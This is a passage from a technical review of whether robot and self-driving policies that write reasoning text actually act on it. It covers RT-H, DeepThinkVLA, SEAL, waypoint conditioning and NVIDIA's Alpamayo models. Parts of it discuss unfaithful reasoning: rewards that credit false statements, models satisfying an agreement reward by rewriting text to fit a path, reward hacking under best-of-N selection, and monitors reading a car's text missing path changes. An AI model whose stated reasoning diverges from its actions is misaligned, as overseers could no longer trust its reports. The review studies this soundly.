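The starting rate of 32% is also fairly low. In the main comparison, ECoT's success rates on these three task types ranged from 30% to 67%, so the 32% probably comes from new runs or harder variants. If the researchers picked variants on which ECoT had just failed, its success rate would have risen somewhat on a second attempt even without help, though hardly by 48 points.

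### RT-H: correcting a single phrase

ECoT's method of labeling movements comes from *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024), an earlier policy that writes only a movement phrase before acting. *RT-H* prompts a 55-billion-parameter network twice at each step. In response to the first prompt, the network names the motion the robot should make, with a phrase such as "move arm forward". The second prompt contains that phrase, the image and the instruction, and the network responds with the action. A program derived the more than 2,500 different training phrases from the robot's recorded motion.

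A phrase describes the general motion, and the network fills in the details. During "move arm forward", the arm also tilts a little if it is about to grasp a napkin. "Move arm left" positions an oatmeal packet above a bowl in one task and fits a lid onto a jar in another. A person can therefore correct the robot without specifying millimeters. They press a key and type a phrase, or use a shortcut for a common one, and their phrase replaces the network's in the second prompt. A display can show them the phrase the network had generated.

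Belkhale and colleagues tested the policy on eight hard tasks, such as opening and closing a jar of pistachios, with ten trials per task. They also collected 30 successful corrected runs for each task and used them for further training.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| RT-2, which writes no phrases | 25% |
| RT-2, trained further on teleoperated corrections | 13% |
| RT-H | 40% |
| RT-H, trained further on corrected phrases and the resulting actions | about 49% |
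| RT-H, trained further on corrected phrases only | 63% |
| RT-H, with a person correcting phrases during the run | close to 100% |

The version that reached 63% learned only which phrase to choose and when. It needed no more training on movement because it had already turned the typed phrases into suitable actions during the corrected runs. Adding those actions to the training made the result worse. The network had produced them itself, and some were very small, so it learned to barely move at certain points, such as after gripping the jar lid.

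Teleoperated corrections lowered RT-2's success rate. Belkhale and colleagues suspect that the people's movements differed too much from the original training data, and that 30 runs per task in a single round were too few. RT-2 was also the weaker policy before the corrections, so the fairest comparison is between the changes in success rate, a gain of 23 points with language corrections and a loss of 12 with teleoperated ones. These 2024 results, with a network that started at 40%, don't show how the two kinds of correction would compare on current policies.

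RT-H provides some evidence that the action follows the meaning of the phrase. Belkhale and colleagues typed phrases that made no sense for the task, such as moving the arm away from a jar that the robot was supposed to close, and the arm often did what the phrase said. They give examples but no count. They also compared the network's predicted actions with those in held-out demonstrations. On kitchen tasks, the mean squared error was 24.9 with the network's own phrase and 17.9 with the phrase from the label. The program had computed that label from the same movement the network had to predict, so the phrase contained part of the answer, but the network still had to use the phrase to benefit from it.

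Phrases can also cause failures. RT-H sometimes got stuck repeating "close gripper" after the gripper had closed, where a policy without phrases might have moved on. A person also can't correct what the phrases don't control. If "move arm left" carries the packet past the bowl, the person can only type another phrase and hope for a better movement. Belkhale and colleagues say this rarely happens on familiar tasks but becomes more likely on unfamiliar ones.

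### Correcting DeepThinkVLA's reasoning automatically

RT-H's phrases describe the next fraction of a second, which makes them easy to follow. DeepThinkVLA, a 2.9-billion-parameter policy, writes a new trace before each chunk of ten actions. The trace is closer to ordinary reasoning and states which objects are present, where they are, and what the robot should do next. In *When Reasoning Helps Action* (October 2026), Karnik, Lee and colleagues at Stanford tested whether better traces improve the robot's performance. They distinguish "correctability", whether a method can detect and fix bad reasoning, from "actionability", whether the fix changes the robot's behavior in the intended direction.

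Claude Opus 5, a VLM, judged the traces using the same images the policy received. It labeled four kinds of claim as correct, incorrect or unclear: whether the gripper was holding something, what the robot should do next, where objects were, and what they were. It found an error in 42.8% of DeepThinkVLA's traces. According to one trace, the robot was holding a moka pot and about to put it on the stove, but the gripper was empty.

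Karnik and colleagues used 47,298 judged traces to train a separate 3-billion-parameter network, which estimates from the images and the text so far whether the finished trace will be correct. When the estimate drops below a threshold, their method changes the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens. The new probability of a token w is proportional to

p(w) · exp(β · (g(w) − ḡ))

where p(w) is the policy's own probability, g(w) is the estimated log-odds of a correct trace if w comes next, ḡ is the average of g over the ten tokens, and β is 10. Suppose one token leads toward "holding" and has a g that is 0.1 below average, while another leads toward "approaching" and has a g that is 0.1 above. The method then makes the second token about seven times as likely relative to the first as it was before.

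Accuracy rose from 69.3% to 90.2% for claims about the gripper's hold and from 68.8% to 85.9% for claims about the next action. It barely changed for claims about places and object names. The correcting network was trained on a VLM judge's labels, so part of the gain may come from matching how that judge labels claims. Karnik and colleagues report no check by a second judge for this policy.

Correcting the traces did not raise the robot's success rate, which was 78.86% without correction and 78.26% with it on 1,509 episodes of LIBERO-Plus. The correction did change individual outcomes, turning 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. These results make an average benefit of more than about one percentage point unlikely. The policy failed in about a fifth of the episodes, so there was plenty of room for improvement, and the correction most improved the claims that should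 matter most for the gripper.

Karnik and colleagues also checked whether the gripper's movements matched the reasoning text. They searched the traces for stated intentions to grasp or release, and measured whether the fingers moved at least 2 millimeters in the matching direction during the next ten actions. Without correction, the fingers did so in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and stayed roughly where they were in 76.1%. When the stated intention was to release, the fingers closed nearly three times as often as they opened.

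The 76.1% overstates the disagreement, since an intention to grasp a bowl may appear in the text well before the arm reaches it. With the corrected traces, the fingers followed the text in 14.0% of cases and contradicted it in 10.4%. The share of cases with any movement hardly changed, from 23.9% to 24.4%, so the apparent improvement in control may only mean that the corrected text described much the same movement more accurately.

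### Inverting the text, deleting it, or replacing it with gibberish

In a separate experiment, Karnik and colleagues replaced the trace and ran the same 100 simulated episodes under eight conditions. One used correct reasoning. Four each inverted one kind of claim and left the rest of the text alone, for example by changing "is now holding" to "is now not holding" or "grasp" to "release". Two others replaced the trace with gibberish or removed it. The right-hand column shows how often the gripper command differed from the original run, counting only chunks whose text was edited.

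| Text given to the policy | Success | Gripper command changed |
|---|---|---|
| Its own trace | 86% | – |
| Correct reasoning | 89% | 19.1% |
| Inverted: what the gripper holds | 87% | 26.7% |
| Inverted: object names | 87% | 25.8% |
| Inverted: positions | 88% | 24.2% |
| Inverted: next action | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| No text | 91% | 18.6% |

None of the differences in success is statistically significant. With 100 episodes per condition, the experiment could have missed an effect of several points. But success was five points higher with "grasp" and "release" swapped than with the original trace, and a policy that followed its text would have failed far more often after that swap.

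The text influences the action, because changing it altered the gripper command in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the edited chunks. Some of these differences may be knock-on effects, since if the gripper closes slightly earlier in one run, the later commands in the two runs no longer apply to the same situation. Either way, the changes had little to do with what the text meant. Supplying correct reasoning changed the command about as often as removing the text did, and inverting the next action changed it less often than gibberish did. Karnik and colleagues also measured how much closer the gripper came to the target object under each condition. The largest difference from the original run was 1.3 millimeters, which could be chance.

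Earlier tests by the policy's developers also found that deleting the reasoning had little effect, but unlike the later tests, they found that wrong text lowered success. *DeepThinkVLA* reports average success on the four standard LIBERO suites of 96.8% with the full trace, 96.5% with the trace hidden and 85.1% with random reasoning. Most of the drop with random reasoning came from the Goal suite, where success fell to 60.2%. All ten tasks in that suite share one scene, so the image doesn't show which task the robot should do, and misleading text can interfere more. Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* that the object names in DeepThinkVLA's traces can influence its success, mainly on tasks where language alone determines the goal.

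So the meaning of the text does matter to this policy, but it seems to matter much more when the text settles something the image leaves open than when it concerns something visible, such as whether the gripper is empty. Unfortunately, a person watching a robot will often want to correct that kind of visible error.

The same correction method raised the share of correct reasoning traces from 75.9% to 90.0% on Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA. Among the 300 simulated drives in which the uncorrected model had strayed more than 30 meters from the recorded route, collisions fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. Over all 888 drives, collisions fell by less than one percentage point, which could be chance, but the car's path came closer to the recorded one. So DeepThinkVLA's weak response to correction does not hold for all policies that reason in text.

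### Sensitivity to text and obedience to its meaning

Suppose someone replaces the trace z with an edited trace z′ and leaves the observation o alone. The action is *sensitive* to the text if

π(a | z′, o) ≠ π(a | z, o)

for at least some edits. *Obedience* requires more. The action has to shift toward what z′ describes, and it has to stay about the same if z′ is only a paraphrase of z. Causal dependence, as this subject needs it, means obedience. Deleting the text tests only sensitivity, as does replacing it with gibberish.

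Almost any network that can attend to the trace will be sensitive to it, because every token it attends to, even a meaningless one, affects the internal vectors from which it computes the action. If the gripper is near the point where it should close, a small disturbance can make it close a few steps earlier or later. The command then changes even though nothing in the text was about timing. A network may also respond to the mere presence of text, because it had text in that position throughout training. To separate such effects from a response to meaning, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, compared edits that change the meaning with paraphrases.

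A policy has to learn to follow its reasoning text, and ordinary demonstrations don't teach this well. Because the text labels are supposed to match the images and recorded actions, the network can often predict the action from either the text or the image. The two almost never disagree in the training examples, so training doesn't determine which one the network should follow when a person later edits the text.

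DeepThinkVLA's developers anticipated part of this problem. After imitation, they trained the policy by reinforcement learning in simulation, and they argue that this ties the text to task success. The reward depends on whether the robot completes the task, with a small addition for correct formatting. The meaning of the trace earns nothing. For attempt i in a group of attempts at the same task, every token gets the same score,

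A(i) = (R(i) − mean of R) / (standard deviation of R)

where R is the reward. If six of eight attempts succeed and all eight have the right format, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, each token in a successful attempt scores about +0.58 and each token in a failed one about −1.73. The training then makes the positively scored tokens more likely. A false statement that the robot is holding the pot gets +0.58 as well, provided that the robot went on to finish the task.

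This training could even make the robot's actions follow the text less closely. Karnik and colleagues found that about three in ten of the policy's claims about its grip were wrong. A robot that acted on those wrong claims would try to put down objects it had never picked up. Attempts that followed the image instead would succeed more often, so the reward would favor ignoring the text about its grip. Correcting the text afterward would then have little effect on the action, because the part of the network that produces the action would already have learned not to rely on the text. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it fits the results.

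The developers cite the trace's benefit under altered physics as evidence of a causal link. When they restricted the simulated arm's joints, success fell by 24.4 points with the trace and by 27.7 with it hidden. This is a modest benefit from having the text, and it doesn't show that the arm would follow an edited version. Reinforcement learning alone can't be what makes text ineffective, because Alpamayo 1.5 also went through it.

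### What could make edits reliable

One approach is to withhold inputs that would let the action step ignore the text. In 2026, Chen and colleagues built steerable policies whose low-level VLA receives the images and a command, but not the user's instruction or the reasoning behind the command. They expect this VLA to learn fewer accidental links between task, reasoning and action than a single network would. For instance, if a task always involves the same object, a network that receives the task can learn to fetch that object whatever the command is. The π0.5 model also leaves the instruction out of its low-level step, and Hybrid Training does so in its "follow" mode. Leaving it out isn't strictly necessary, since RT-H's action step receives the whole task and people could still correct the robot.

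Whether the action follows a correction also depends on the kind of text. RT-H's phrases come directly from the movement, so a phrase and the action after it almost always match, and a new phrase calls for a visibly different movement. A sentence about a moka pot, by contrast, might remain true for several seconds while the arm does many different things. When Belkhale and colleagues replaced each phrase with an arbitrary number, success dropped sharply, even though the numbers carried the same information. Wording helps because phrases like "move arm forward" and "move arm forward and left" share words and most of the movement, so what the network learns about one helps it with the other. Arbitrary numbers lack this overlap, and a person couldn't easily type a sensible correction with them.

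Chen and colleagues label the same recordings with several kinds of command, from whole tasks to pixel positions, and train on one chosen at random for each frame. A person whose correction fails can therefore try another kind of command. If the policy doesn't recognize the word "screwdriver", "pick up the object at" a given pixel might still work. The high success rate under human-chosen commands suggests that the policy follows them. But the people in that test were trying to complete the task, so their commands mostly matched what a sensible policy would have done from the image. Commands that contradict the obvious action would be a stricter test.

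Varied wording alone doesn't train a network to follow the text over the image, because all the commands for a given frame describe the same recorded movement. The network needs training data with scenes in which different text goes with different actions. BridgeData V2 provides some, since it has many tasks per scene. Developers could add more in simulation by changing a subtask in the trace and rewarding the robot for carrying out the new version, even when that isn't the original task.

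A policy trained this way would also be more likely to act on errors in its own reasoning text. DeepThinkVLA can complete a task while its text describes an object that it isn't holding, because its actions don't depend much on that description. If its text had the same error rate but its actions followed the text more closely, it might fail more often when nobody was there to correct it.

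## SEAL: correct plans followed by wrong movements

DeepThinkVLA often completed a task after writing something false about it, but a policy can also write a correct plan and then make a movement that doesn't carry it out. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA and Carnegie Mellon University studied this second problem in *Do What You Say*. In one of their simulated tasks, the robot has to put the alphabet soup and the butter in a basket. The policy writes that it needs to pick up the soup, but the arm grasps the cream cheese.

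The training tasks may explain why. One pairs soup with cream cheese and another pairs cream cheese with butter, but none pairs soup with butter. An arm that repeats familiar movements could easily end up at the cream cheese.

Wu and colleagues call the mismatch a lack of "embodied CoT faithfulness". What they measure is plan-outcome agreement, not causal dependence.

The policy, π0-reason, is a version of π0 that switches between reasoning in text and acting, as OneTwoVLA does. The text lists the steps of the task, the steps already completed and the step to do now. After training on demonstrations of ten LIBERO tasks, the policy wrote correct plans for those tasks 100% of the time, and most of its failures came from actions that didn't carry out the plans. Perfect planning is a modest achievement on LIBERO because the plans hardly vary, but it means that better plans could not have prevented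 the failures.

### Trying each step in simulation first

SEAL, the method in *Do What You Say*, leaves the trained policy unchanged and adds a check before each step of the plan:

1. The policy samples ten action sequences for the current step. They differ because the action head starts from different random noise each time.
2. Ten copies of a simulator carry out one sequence each. The policy needs new images every few actions, so sampling and simulation alternate until the policy outputs the token for thinking again.
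3. GPT-4o receives the text of the step, an image from the start of the task and two images from the end of the simulated attempt. It answers yes or no to whether the attempt achieved the step.
4. The robot executes the first attempt that GPT-4o accepts.

Suppose each sample achieves the step with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of K samples does so is

1 − (1 − p)^K

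If each sample succeeds with probability p = 0.3, ten samples include at least one success 97% of the time. A judge that makes no errors would find a success whenever there is one.

Now suppose the judge accepts a successful attempt with probability t and a failed one with probability f. It accepts a random sample with probability a = p·t + (1 − p)·f, and the robot achieves the step with probability

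(p·t / a) · (1 − (1 − a)^K)

With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, this comes to 78% for ten samples, and more samples cannot raise it above 79%. Putting two objects in a basket takes four steps (pick up, place, pick up, place). The chance of getting all four right is about 37% with this judge and 89% with a perfect one.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found the same kind of ceiling in programming, where a language model keeps writing programs until one passes a set of tests. Some wrong programs passed because the tests were incomplete, and weaker models wrote more of these. The formula gives the same pattern for robots. With the same judge, lowering p from 0.3 to 0.1 lowers the ceiling from 79% to 50%.

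The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because all ten samples come from the same network and the same image and may share an error. For example, a policy that always succeeds in half of the scenes and always fails in the other half has an average p of 0.5, but extra samples don't help it.

### Results in familiar and changed tasks

Wu and colleagues compared SEAL with π0, with π0-reason on its own, and with V-GPS, which also samples several actions from π0. V-GPS picks among short action chunks using a learned estimate of how much each will help complete the task. The table gives success rates over 50 trials per task, after training on their largest dataset, which covers all the LIBERO-90 and LIBERO-Long tasks.

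| Test | π0 | V-GPS | π0-reason | SEAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten familiar tasks | 85% | 87% | 89% | 97% |
| Same tasks, reworded instructions | 73% | 71% | 86% | 95% |
| Same tasks, objects described differently | 72% | 81% | 81% | 91% |
| Same tasks, other objects changed or added | 84% | 83% | 91% | 98% |
| Same tasks, new background and camera view | 28% | 23% | 25% | 45% |
| 13 new combinations of learned behaviors | 16% | 16% | 38% | 53% |

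The reported gain of 8 points on familiar tasks is slightly too high for this dataset. π0-reason's results on the individual tasks average 91%, not 89%, so the gain is about 6 points. With a medium-sized training set, the gain was 8 points, from 86% to 94%.

The reported improvement of up to 15% over prior work is the difference between SEAL and π0-reason on new combinations, such as soup with butter. V-GPS did no better than π0 on these combinations. The V-GPS estimate of progress kept rising even when the robot was doing the wrong thing, which Wu and colleagues attribute to a weak language encoder.

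SEAL's selection among samples did almost nothing until the policy had enough training data to produce good ones. On new combinations, SEAL scored 16% after training on the smallest dataset, two points below π0-reason, and 26% after training on the medium one, three points above. These averages are hard to compare because the number of test tasks also grew with the dataset, from two to nine to 13. On the two tasks that appear in all three tests, SEAL averaged 16%, 7% and 71% with the smallest, medium and largest datasets, while π0-reason averaged 18%, 3% and 36%.

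The results also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. With the largest dataset, SEAL raised success from 30% to 82% for cream cheese with tomato sauce and from 42% to 60% for soup with butter, but only from 0% to 4% for milk with butter. The policy may almost never have produced a usable movement for the milk, although a wrong plan or a wrong verdict could also have kept success low.

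Going from one sample to ten raised success on new combinations by 15 points, though each additional sample helped less. It also shortened successful runs because the robot spent less time on failed grasps.

### The cost in time and the need for a simulator

Using ten samples raised the average computing time per control step from 147 to 347 milliseconds, but SEAL would be slower on a real robot than this average suggests. Each GPT-4o query takes 7 to 10 seconds, which the average spreads over the many small actions in a step of the plan. A real arm would have to wait for GPT-4o's response before starting to move. For a task with four steps, these waits would total at least 28 to 40 seconds, plus the time to simulate the attempts.

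SEAL also had perfect foresight in these tests, because it tried out actions in the same simulator that scored the robot. When GPT-4o accepts an attempt, the software sets all ten copies of the simulator to the state at the end of that attempt and continues from there. The accepted attempt therefore serves as the execution and is never repeated, so its result can't change. Rejected attempts are undone, so a bottle knocked over in one is standing again afterward. Wu and colleagues ran no trials on a real robot. They expect that on one, a learned world model (a network that predicts the results of actions) or a detailed digital copy of the scene would replace the simulator.

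An earlier project with the same first author, *From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), did use a learned world model on a real arm. It sampled 100 action plans from a policy that writes no text, sorted them into six groups, and used the world model to predict an outcome for each group. A VLM described the six outcomes and picked the one that best suited the user's request. Success rose from 30% to 80% at picking up a cup, from 20% to 70% with a bag of chips, and from 10% to 70% at moving a fork to a bowl. Each result came from 20 trials, and each decision took 3.7 seconds.

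These results depended on training the VLM to interpret the world model's internal vectors. Without such training, GPT-4o correctly described what the robot had done in 52% of cases from real images of the outcome and in 35% from predicted ones. The trained VLM reached 82%. GPT-4o's task in SEAL is easier because it only has to answer yes or no about one step, but Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes misjudged whether the gripper was touching an object and did worse when one object hid another. A current VLM would probably make fewer such errors.

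A world model also needs the right training data, because one trained only on good grasps may predict a good grasp even for a bad candidate. In *Does Your World Model Know Actions Have Consequences?*, Gaggar, Berry and Murphey (2026) measured how well a model predicts the difference that a small change to an action makes, which is necessary for comparing candidates. They trained one version on successful demonstrations and another on similar data with random noise in the actions. Both predicted the simulated scene about equally well, but the version trained with noise predicted the effect of a changed action about 16% more accurately when pushing a cube and 48% more accurately when inserting a peg.

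In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how such prediction errors affect a robot. They sampled actions from π0.5 in 60 simulated cases, scored the predicted results for progress and safety, and executed the highest-scoring action. With an accurate simulator, going from one sample to 75 raised the rate of safe success from 43.8% to 49.8%. With deliberate errors in the predictions, the rate rose only to 47.0%.

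In some groups of tasks, more samples made results worse. When the simulated arm responded too strongly to commands, safe success in one group of tasks around people fell from 82% with 30 samples to 70% with 75. That group had only 50 trials per setting, and Khattar and colleagues chose it because it showed the problem clearly. The mechanism is general, though, because the highest-scoring candidate tends to be one whose simulated score is too high, and a larger set contains more extreme errors. SEAL avoids part of this problem by taking the first accepted attempt, so the share of wrong attempts among those it accepts doesn't grow with the number of samples.

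### When the plan itself is wrong

SEAL checks the movement only against the policy's own text. If the user asks for a screwdriver but the plan is to pick up a hammer, SEAL will reject any samples that happen to reach for the screwdriver. Without SEAL, the robot might succeed by ignoring its text. SEAL's check suits familiar LIBERO tasks, where the plans are right, but would work badly on ECoT's screwdriver test.

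*Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (Kwok, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares actions with the user's instruction instead. A network trained to match recorded actions to their images and instructions scores each candidate action without simulating it. Sampling and scoring 16 candidates takes about 0.45 seconds. On two real-robot tasks, the method raised success by 30 and 60 points. A wrong plan can't affect its scores, but because it doesn't predict outcomes, it can't directly detect that a well-aimed grasp will slip. *τ0-VLA* (2026) uses extra computation to choose the subtask rather than the action.

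Developers can also train a policy to match its actions to its text, so that it needs only one sample at run time. *From Reasoning to Action* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to choose the noise from which the action head starts. During training, the network tried eight starting points and earned a reward when the action matched the movement described in the text, and when a predicted image showed the gripper near the position in the text. The gripper's state then matched the text in 91.8% of cases, up from 69.8%, and the average position error fell from 0.40 to 0.17 centimeters. Success rose much less, from 47.5% to 51.8% on VLABench and from 73.5% to 75.5% on RoboCasa, another simulated benchmark. With about 500 trials per result, either gain could be due to chance.

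### Agreement without dependence

High agreement between plan and movement does not show that a policy uses its plan. A policy could write "pick up the soup" but ignore the text when it moves, grasping the soup or the cream cheese with equal probability. With ten samples and a perfect judge, SEAL would still make the movement match the plan 99.9% of the time. It would do equally well if someone changed "soup" to "cream cheese" in the plan. The whole system would follow the text because the judge compares the movements with it, even though the text has no effect on the network that produces them.

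Even when measured without a judge, agreement between a plan and the robot's movements doesn't show that the plan caused them. To test that, researchers have to change the plan itself and see whether the movements change. Karnik and colleagues did this with DeepThinkVLA's text, and Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026) did it with numerical plans in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*.

The SEAL paper uses an adapted π0.5 whose VLM writes up to seven waypoints. Each waypoint gives a position for the arm to reach, an open or closed gripper, and the number of actions to take on the way. The action head receives the images, the instruction and one waypoint at a time, and turns that waypoint into movement.

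Their first measure, sensitivity, compares the effect of changing a waypoint with the action head's own random variation. If a(q, ε) is the action for target position q and starting noise ε, then

S = median of ‖a(q′, ε) − a(q, ε)‖ / median of ‖a(q, ε′) − a(q, ε)‖

where q′ is a changed position and ε′ is new noise. A sensitivity of 100% means that changing the waypoint alters the action as much as drawing new noise does. The second measure, utility, is the success lost when the positions are erased from the plan:

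U = success with the plan intact − success with the positions erased

Xie and colleagues erase a position by replacing it with the arm's current position, so an arm following the plan would stay where it is.

The first version of the policy succeeded in 91% of 500 trials on LIBERO-Long, but the planned positions had almost no effect on the movement (a sensitivity of 0.6%), and the robot did just as well when every one of them was wrong (a utility of zero). By comparison, swapping the main camera image changed the actions by 281% of the noise level, and swapping the instruction changed them by 158%. Someone who looked only at the success rate would probably have concluded that the plans were working.

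### Getting the action head to use the waypoints

Xie and colleagues first tried feeding the waypoint into every layer of the action head. Sensitivity rose to 348%, but success fell to 15%. The distance from the arm's current position to the waypoint is roughly the sum of the movements the action head has to predict. If the waypoint is 10 centimeters to the right and ten actions away, the network can get close to the right answer by predicting 1 centimeter to the right each time. It can learn to do this without using the images, but then it can't correct the arm's path when the waypoint is slightly off.

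Their solution, normalized goal modulation (NGM), keeps the connection to every layer but limits it in three ways:

- The connection works fully only in the first half of the denoising process, when the rough direction of the movement takes shape. It then fades and is off for the last fifth, so the images can guide the details.
- During training, random noise shifts the waypoint while the correct actions stay the same. The network can't get the actions by dividing up the distance and has to check the images.
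- In 15% of training examples, a placeholder replaces the waypoint, so that the network also learns to act without one.

| How the action head receives the waypoint | Success | Sensitivity | Response to images, relative to first row | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As extra input tokens | 91.0% | 0.6% | 100% | 0 points |
| In every layer, without limits | 15% | 348% | 27% | 14 points |
| NGM | 96.2% | 42.6% | 82% | 7.4 points |

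The policy in the middle row depended heavily on its plan but failed at most tasks, so high sensitivity to the plan does not ensure success. NGM made the policy depend on its plan and also raised its success rate by more than chance variation between trials would explain. But Xie and colleagues trained each version only once, so part of the gain could come from differences between training runs.

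Even with NGM, the robot succeeded in 88.8% of trials when its plan specified staying in place, so it can usually complete the task from the images and the instruction. The test doesn't separate the loss of a helpful plan from the harm of a misleading one. Replacing the waypoint with the training placeholder would come closer to removing the plan. Neither measure shows whether the arm moves toward the new position, and sensitivity measures only how much the action changes.

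The "fast" in the paper's title refers to how the VLM writes the plan. Generating a whole waypoint in each pass, instead of one number at a time, cut planning time on a real two-armed robot from 1.09 seconds to 0.13 and increased the share of time the arms were moving from 29% to 66%. Across three real tasks, the robot succeeded in 51 of 60 attempts with NGM and 46 of 60 without it, a difference that could be chance. Xie and colleagues measured sensitivity and utility only in simulation.

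## Driving models: whether stated reasons determine the path

The plans in Xie and colleagues' test were numbers, so changing a plan meant changing a position. A driving model's reasoning trace usually also contains a reason, such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crosswalk", and the model then outputs a path for the next few seconds. Several groups have tested whether the path depends on the reason. Many used NVIDIA's Alpamayo models, which anyone can download and which *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) calls the common test bed for such work.

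### How Alpamayo-R1 learned to give reasons

The model in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) receives camera images and the car's recent motion, writes a short explanation, and outputs a path of 64 positions covering the next 6.4 seconds. An action head like π0's produces the path by flow matching. The head can use the VLM's internal vectors for the images and the car's motion as well as those for the explanation, so it could produce the path without using the explanation.

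NVIDIA's developers found three faults in existing collections of driving explanations. Some explanations, such as advice to be cautious, were too vague to imply any particular maneuver. Others cited irrelevant facts like sunny weather. Still others cited events that had not happened yet, because the annotator could see the whole video. They designed their "Chain of Causation" labels to avoid these faults. Each label contains at most one speed decision and one steering decision from a fixed list of 15, such as yielding or changing lanes, and may cite only evidence from the two seconds before the decision.

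Human annotators first watch those two seconds and list whatever might affect the driving, such as a pedestrian at the curb. They then watch the next six seconds, pick the decision the driver made, and explain it using their list. Other AI models, such as GPT-5, labeled most of the 700,000 video segments by a similar procedure, and people labeled or verified roughly a tenth.

This keeps hindsight out of the listed causes, but the reasons are still guesses about someone else's driving, much like ECoT's explanations of arm movements.

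### Better paths, and a reward for agreement

To measure the benefit, the developers trained three versions of the same 0.5-billion-parameter model. One output only a path, one first wrote simple motions such as "steer left", and one first wrote a full reason. On difficult scenes, they sampled six paths from each version and measured how far the closest one was from the human driver's path. The average error was 0.994 meters without text, 0.928 with motions and 0.868 with reasons. Reasons reduced the error by about 12%, and simple motions gave about half of that reduction. The gain from motions fits Sun and colleagues' finding that descriptions of the upcoming movement were the most useful fields for a robot arm.

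The car left the road in 11% of 75 difficult simulated scenarios, down from 17%. The reported 25% reduction in close encounters is a drop from 4% to 3%, with margins of two to three points on each figure, so it could be chance. Writing a 40-token reason raised the total delay from 29 to 99 milliseconds, which is still far less than ECoT's delay of several seconds.

These gains are real, but they don't show that the stated reasons determine the path. The version without text was never trained to write reasons, so some of the benefit may come from that training, as it did in ECoT-Lite.

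Imitation doesn't ensure that the path matches the text, so the developers added reinforcement learning. A large reasoning model grades each explanation from 0 to 5 against the label. To check that the path agrees with the text, a program converts the path into simple motions and compares them with the maneuver in the text. The reward is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 otherwise. Further terms reward paths that are smooth, free of collisions and close to the human driver's. The table shows the effect of adding the rewards one at a time.

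| Training | Grade for reasoning | Agreement of text and path | Path error | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 2.12 m | 6.9% |
| Reward for reasoning | 4.5 | 0.53 | 2.19 m | 5.8% |
| Rewards for reasoning and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 1.92 m | 6.2% |
| Rewards for reasoning, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 1.94 m | 3.7% |

Rewarding only the quality of the reasons made the text and path agree less often, so a model can learn to write better explanations without learning to follow them when driving. The reward for agreement corrected this, but a model can earn it either by changing its path to fit the text or by changing its text to fit a path it would have produced anyway.

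### Training without the reasons

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, withheld information during training to find out what a driving model needs. Their dataset, DriveMind, contains about 50,000 scenes from recorded drives. GPT-4.1 received the contents of each scene and the path the human driver took, and wrote an explanation of that path. The dataset keeps the explanations and images separate from what they call priors, which are text descriptions of the car's current state, past positions and navigation goal. They trained versions of the same 7-billion-parameter VLM, leaving out different parts of the data for each.

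Removing the explanations lowered the planning scores only slightly, while removing the priors, which are the car's state and navigation inputs, lowered them a lot. A model given only the priors, with no images or explanations, did as well as the full model or better. Song and colleagues also measured attention, or how strongly the network draws on each earlier token, and found that it relied mainly on the priors when predicting the path. They propose that the reasoning is a byproduct of training and does not cause the plan.

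Training did not restore the link between reasoning and path in any version they tested. But their reinforcement learning used only 1,000 scenes and rewarded accurate positions, accurate speeds and correct formatting, none of which requires the model to use its text. They also tested OmniDrive, a model trained on questions about alternative maneuvers, and found that it too relied on the priors. Manalu and colleagues point out that the part of OmniDrive that predicts its path doesn't receive the text, so the model could not have followed its reasoning.

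Manalu and colleagues also object to the design. If a model learns to drive well without explanations, then explanations aren't necessary for a good score, but a model trained with them might still use them. Only editing the explanations that the trained model writes could show whether it ignores them.

Song and colleagues proposed a test for finished models, but it changes the priors rather than the text. They shift the car's speed or past positions slightly and measure how much the planning score drops. A large drop suggests that the model relies on the exact values, but a small drop wouldn't show that it uses its stated reasons, since it might be relying on the images.

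### Comparing the text with the scene and the path

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, examined 300 outputs of Alpamayo-R1, from three runs on each of 100 recorded drives. A program searched the text for keywords and compared them with the labeled objects in the scene and with the path. The match was 35.3% for objects and 49.6% for maneuvers, and the paper's main "fidelity" score of 42.5% is the average of the two. In a separate calculation that ignored the objects, consistency between text and path averaged 48.3%. In 37.9% of the cases where the text said the car would stop, the path did not include a stop.

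Some of these numbers overstate the model's failures. The program required the text to mention any pedestrian up to 30 meters ahead of or behind the car and up to 15 meters to either side, which can include people on the sidewalk whom the car has already passed. NVIDIA had trained the model to mention only what affects its decision, so the 94 scenes with "missed pedestrians" can't all be counted as dangerous oversights. A stop counted only if the car was nearly stationary at the end of the path, so stopping briefly and driving on would count as a failure.

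The 48.3% average is also hard to reconcile with the detailed results. Mayumu and colleagues count 78 mismatches between text and path. They report agreement of 62.1% for stopping, 69.0% for slowing down, and 100% for both keeping the lane and nudging sideways, all well above the average. Outputs in which the program could not recognize a maneuver may have lowered the average.

In another test, Mayumu and colleagues blurred the front camera images and covered a tenth of the image area. In 14.3% of 265 valid cases, the path changed but the text stayed the same, so anyone monitoring the car through its text would have missed the change. In 83.4% of cases both changed, which they classify as faithful. That label is generous, because both can change without either affecting the other, and in 88 of the 100 drives the text also differed between runs in which only the random seed changed.

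The 300 outputs also can't be used to judge NVIDIA's reward for agreement. According to Manalu and colleagues, the released Alpamayo-R1 received only imitation training, while its successor, Alpamayo 1.5, also received reinforcement learning.

### Replacing the reason

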